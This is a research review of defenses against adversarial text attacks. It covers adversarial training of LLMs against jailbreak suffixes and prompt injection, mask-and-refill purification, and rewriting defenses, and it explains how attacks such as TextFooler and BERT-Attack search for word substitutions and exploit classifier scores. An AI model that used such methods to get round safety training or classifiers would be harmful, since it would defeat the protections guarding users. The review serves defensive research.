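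Embedding-space training protects large language models well against some changes to actual text but hardly at all against others. The usual aim is to make a model refuse harmful requests however an attacker words them. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) trained Llama3-8B this way, limiting only the number of steps, as FreeLB++ does. This cut the success rate of attacks that add an optimized string of tokens to a request from 39% to 4%, but natural-sounding prompts written by another language model still succeeded 88% of the time, down from 98%. Adding varied prompts of this kind to the training data cut the share of requests that got through with at least one of five attacks from 88% to 36%. However, the added prompts came from the same kind of generator as the strongest attack, an advantage much like knowing the attacker's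 synonyms. The training can also make a model less useful. In Fu and Wang's tests, the share of Mistral-7B's answers that a judge preferred to a reference model's fell from 91% to 16%. For instructions hidden in documents that a model reads, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *SecPO* that training on plain text worked better. Attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time after plain-text training, compared with 2.2% to 7.0% for six versions with added adversarial embeddings.

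## Can an attacker's changes be removed before the classifier reads the text?

Purification rewrites each input before classification so that the attacker's changes lose their effect, whereas training on shifted embeddings tries to make the classifier less sensitive to changed words. Purification comes from image classification, where a defender adds random noise to a picture to drown out the attacker's small, carefully chosen changes, then removes the noise with a generative model. The classifier gets a picture that looks much like the original, and the defender doesn't need to know how the attack worked.

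Words can't be made slightly noisy in this way, so Linyang Li, Song and Qiu hide some at random and use BERT to fill the gaps. They first described the method in *Rebuild and Ensemble* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of their purification paper.

### Hiding words and filling them in

The defense uses one BERT model with two output layers, one for filling in hidden words and one for classifying. For each text, it does the following:

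1. It makes ten copies of the text.
2. In each copy, it hides some randomly chosen words behind masks and inserts extra masks at random places.
3. It fills every mask with a word that BERT finds likely in that context.
4. It classifies each refilled copy, which gives a probability for every category.
5. It averages the ten probabilities for each category and picks the category with the highest average.

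A masked language model tends to fill gaps with ordinary words, so it may replace an attacker's odd word with a more natural one. But most of the attacker's changes remain in any single copy. If a copy hides 30% of the words and the attacker has changed ten, about seven of the changed words stay visible. The defense therefore depends on averaging across copies as well as refilling the hidden words.

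Li and colleagues give the example of a film review whose writer knows that "oil can not last forever". An ordinary BERT classifier correctly rated the review positive, with a probability of 93.2%. BERT-Attack lowered this to 38.3% with a few changes, such as "possess" for "have" and "spins" for "revolves". Against the purified classifier, the attack changed many more words, producing phrases such as "oils can not last endless", and still failed. The four refilled copies printed in the paper scored 80.4%, 81.4%, 76.2% and 78.5% positive. One restored "forever", but all four kept most of the attacker's words, and one turned "powerboards" into "power skateboards".

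In a second review, the defense failed. The correct label's probability was 75.0%, 22.0%, 57.1% and 39.6% in the four printed copies, and the overall average was 49.4%. Because the average was so close to 50%, a different random choice of masks might have produced the right answer.

Ordinary training for classification does nothing to preserve BERT's ability to fill masks, so Li and colleagues train both tasks together. They minimize the sum of three losses:

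$$\underbrace{L(F_c(\tilde X),y)+L(F_c(X),y)}_{\text{classify}}+\underbrace{L(F_m(\tilde X),X)}_{\text{fill}}+\underbrace{L(F_m(\tilde X+\delta),X)}_{\text{restore}}$$

X is the original text, X̃ is the same text with 15% of its word pieces masked, and y is the correct label. F_c classifies the text and F_m fills in the masked pieces. The first loss trains the model to classify both versions of the text, and the second trains it to fill the masks. The third adds an embedding shift δ, chosen as in FreeLB to raise the loss, and trains the model to recover every original word from the shifted embeddings. Li and colleagues limit the norm of δ to 0.2, twenty times the usual 0.01, so that the shifts are large enough to imitate real substitutions.

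### Accuracy under attack

The main tests use 1,000 texts from each dataset. These are BERT's percent accuracies under attack, with and without purification. The larger candidate list has 50 words for TextFooler and 48 for BERT-Attack.

| Dataset and candidate list | TextFooler, undefended | TextFooler, purified | BERT-Attack, undefended | BERT-Attack, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, K = 12 | 20.4 | 81.5 | 18.5 | 76.7 |
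| IMDB, K = 50 or 48 | 2.8 | 51.0 | 3.2 | 44.5 |
| AG News, K = 12 | 32.8 | 61.5 | 34.3 | 49.7 |
| AG News, K = 50 or 48 | 19.4 | 34.9 | 14.1 | 22.5 |

Purification lowers accuracy on clean text only slightly, from 94.1% to 93.0% on IMDB and from 92.0% to 90.6% on AG News. It raises accuracy under attack a lot on film reviews and much less on news. This may be partly because news items are short, so an attack leaves fewer unchanged words to support the right answer.

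Li and colleagues consider the smaller candidate list the fairer test because long lists contain many poor substitutes. That fits Chiang and Lee's finding that very few candidates are synonyms. But an attacker can use more than twelve candidates.

The comparison with FreeLB++ on IMDB uses scores obtained under different limits on attackers. The scores listed for FreeLB++, 45.3% and 39.9%, are the same as those in the benchmark by Zongyi Li and colleagues, which set stricter limits. Purification was tested on IMDB with a required sentence similarity of only 0.7, instead of 0.84, and no stated limit on the number of changed words. The attacks on purification were therefore stronger, so its lead of about 5 points probably understates its advantage. Xu and colleagues found that FreeLB++ loses most of its accuracy on IMDB without such limits.

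The published paper's AG News scores for undefended RoBERTa, a variant of BERT trained on more text, repeat the IMDB scores, probably because of a copying error. The 2022 version has separate AG News figures, with 17.9% under TextFooler at K = 50, compared with 34.2% after purification, so the error doesn't change the conclusion that purification helps RoBERTa too.

### Did purification remove the changes or mislead the attacker?

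Li and colleagues tested parts of the method separately on 100 IMDB reviews, using TextFooler with 12 candidates:

| Version | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Undefended BERT | 20 |
| One refilled copy, ordinary training | 20 |
| Many refilled copies, ordinary training | 72 |
| Many copies with hidden words, no refilling | 75 |
| One refilled copy, joint training with shifts | 63 |
| Many refilled copies, joint training with shifts | 86 |

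With ordinary training, refilling one copy gives no protection, but averaging many copies raises accuracy by 52 points. Hiding words without refilling them works just as well, as the 3-point gap between the two methods on 100 reviews could easily be chance. In this experiment, refilling therefore adds nothing until the model has been trained for it. Joint training seems to help, especially with a single copy.

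However, the low score for one copy may be partly due to counting an attack as successful at the first wrong answer, even if the classifier would label the same text correctly with new masks. If random refilling causes a mistake in 1% of queries, an attacker who makes 200 queries has an 87% chance of seeing at least one. Averaging many copies makes these mistakes rarer, even if it removes none of the attacker's changes.

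Randomness can also help the defender by disrupting a greedy search, as it may do for DiffuseDef. Li and colleagues found that more copies didn't raise accuracy further. They suspect that more copies make the scores smoother, which makes useful replacements easier for the attacker to find. If so, some of the protection comes from noise in those scores.

*MaskPure* shows that the defense works better when the attacker sees less detailed scores. It makes 11 copies of the text, hides 30% of the words in each, fills the gaps with one BERT model and classifies the results with another. On AG News, with TextFooler choosing from 12 candidate substitutes per word, accuracy under attack was 63.9% when the defense reported averaged probabilities, 76.3% when it reported each category's share of the votes, and 85.8% when it reported only the winning category. The classifier and the refilling method were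 the same in all three tests, so the 22-point increase comes from hiding the scores.

The averaged score is the best one to compare with Li and colleagues' 61.5%. With 50 candidates, MaskPure's average was 53.5%, well above their 34.9%, although it used no adversarial training. MaskPure argues that this is because training one model for both tasks makes the tasks compete. But on IMDB with 12 candidates, its average was 73.0%, below Li and colleagues' 81.5%. MaskPure used only 100 reviews there, so neither training method is clearly better.

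### The defenders' reply

A defender can reply that hiding scores is a legitimate protection, since many real services return only a category. MaskPure also offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on the attacker's search. It extends RanMASK's argument to copies with refilled words. Suppose a text has j words, each copy leaves k visible, and the attacker changes d. Let p(x) be the share of all possible copies of the original x that the classifier gets right, and p(x′) the share for the altered text. Then:

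$$p(x')\ge p(x)-\beta\Delta,\qquad \Delta=1-\frac{\binom{j-d}{k}}{\binom{j}{k}}$$

Δ is the share of copies in which at least one changed word stays visible. β is the share of those copies that the classifier classifies correctly before the words are changed. If the right-hand side is above one half, a majority vote over all possible copies still gives the correct category.

On AG News, MaskPure reports a median guarantee of one changed word with 30% of the words hidden, and two with 60% or 70% hidden. Each of these figures seems one word too high. The right-hand side can't exceed the share of copies that hide every changed word. With 30% of the words hidden, a single changed word is hidden in only about 30% of copies, less than the required half. With 60% hidden, the argument can cover one changed word, but two changed words are both hidden in only about 35% of copies. Even if the reported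 figures are right, the guarantee covers far fewer changes than the benchmark allows.

A better test would use an attacker who repeats each measurement and averages the results, so that random differences mostly cancel out. The researchers would then retest each successful text with new masks, to exclude attacks that succeeded by chance. If accuracy on IMDB with purification stayed near 81.5%, most of the gain would be real. If it fell toward the undefended 20.4%, most of the gain would have come from disrupting the attacker's search.

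Yang and Li (2024), in *The Best Defense is Attack*, ran a broadly similar test on a different defense, RAPID, and note that such attacks are still little studied for text. RAPID uses a detector to flag texts that look altered, then runs its own attack on each flagged text, looking for small changes that move the classifier away from its presumably wrong answer. Attacks that allowed for randomness lowered RAPID's accuracy by about 3 to 7 points in eleven of twelve combinations of attack and dataset. On AG News under TextFooler, accuracy fell from 92.1% to 89.1%. These modest drops are encouraging, but Li and colleagues' method could lose more because it relies on random masks and RAPID doesn't.

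### Training a model to undo the changes

A rewriter can also learn from examples of attacks. In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) trained T5, a language model that turns one text into another, to reverse TextFooler's changes. Their system, ATINTER, learned from pairs of altered and original texts, including partly altered texts from each stage of an attack. It also trained on unaltered texts paired with themselves so that it would leave normal inputs unchanged.

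Putting ATINTER in front of a BERT classifier raised its score under TextFooler from 18.2% to 73.0% on AG News and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.2 points. On SST-2, a set of very short film reviews, the score rose from 4.8% to 24.0%. Gupta and colleagues calculate these scores by subtracting the attack's success rate from 100, so they may be slightly higher than accuracy under attack. ATINTER doesn't hide random words, so random scores are less likely to explain the gains.

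The system was trained on examples of TextFooler's changes, and it helped less against some other attacks. Against BAE, which takes its replacements from BERT, the SST-2 score rose only from 33.9% to 34.2%. A rewriter trained only on SST-2 raised the AG News score under TextFooler to 30.8%, far below the 73.0% reached by one trained on news. The defense seems to depend heavily on training examples that match both the attack and the kind of text.

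The score also rose with the size of the rewriter. Averaged over five attacks on SST-2, it was 21.9% with a T5 of 60 million parameters (adjustable weights) and 45.9% with one of 3 billion. Gupta and colleagues didn't test attacks aimed at the rewriter, but they expect these to be difficult because an attacker sees only the classifier's scores.

### Large language models as rewriters

A large language model can rewrite a text without any special training. In *Adversarial Text Purification*, Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and reported 81.3% accuracy on AG News under TextFooler with 50 candidates. But their main prompt includes the correct category, which a real defender doesn't know, and asks for a sentence that the classifier will assign to it. A reduced prompt, which they present as evidence that the method can work without the correct label, scored 78%.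 A plain request to paraphrase the text scored 52.7%.

The rewritten texts weren't always faithful to the originals either. One news item reported that consumer prices fell as a sharp rise in energy costs reversed. After the attack and the rewriting, it reported that prices fell because of a significant increase in energy costs. The category was still business, so this counted as a success in the test.

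*Reformulation is All You Need* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used prompts that don't need the correct label. GPT-4o produced three versions of each text: a paraphrase, a summary, and a translation into another language and back. The classifier labeled all three, and the final label was decided by vote. Under attack by TextFooler, this raised accuracy from 4.7% to 79.1%, compared with 24.2% for ATINTER. Accuracy was 74.0% with three small GPT-2 models trained to imitate GPT-4o's rewriting, so a defender could run a similar system locally.

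These results are labeled AG News in the caption but SST-2 in the paper's text. SST-2 is more likely, because the scores for the undefended classifier and ATINTER are close to the 4.8% and 24.0% that Gupta and colleagues measured on SST-2. All the percentages also fit a sample of 277 texts. If the sample was that size, the reported improvement in clean accuracy, from 91.7% to 92.1%, is one more text classified correctly.

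Both teams altered the texts against the undefended classifier and then rewrote them. This is a much easier test for a defense than Li and colleagues' test, in which the attacker could query the purified classifier and keep searching. An attack stops as soon as the classifier's answer changes, so an altered text is often only just across the classifier's boundary, and almost any rewording may move it back. The test does represent an attacker who prepares a text on a copy of the classifier without knowing about the rewriting. But Moraffah and colleagues' large reported lead over Li and colleagues' scores doesn't come from a fair comparison, because the test doesn't show what happens when the attacker can try again.

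### Large language models as classifiers

A large language model could also classify the altered text directly. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that GPT-4o can often understand text despite substituted words, because an ordinary classifier usually labeled GPT-4o's rewrites correctly. But the attacker had chosen those substitutions to fool a different model. Testing GPT-4o as a classifier would require letting the attacker search for substitutions that change GPT-4o's own answers.

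Newer language models don't always resist word changes better than BERT. Yang and Li compared BERT with DeBERTa, a later model of the same general type but not a large language model in today's sense. On AG News without a defense, DeBERTa kept 62.8% accuracy under PWWS, another synonym attack, while BERT kept 32.1%. Under TextFooler, DeBERTa kept 39.9% and BERT kept 50.5%.

*Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) tests language models with TextFooler. It calculates the attack's success rate by dividing the number of successful attacks by the number of all test texts, including those the model got wrong before the attack, so comparing the rates of different models requires care. If a model labels only half the texts correctly, the success rate can't exceed 50%, even if the attacker flips every correct answer. Dividing by only the correctly labeled texts would give 100%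 in that case.
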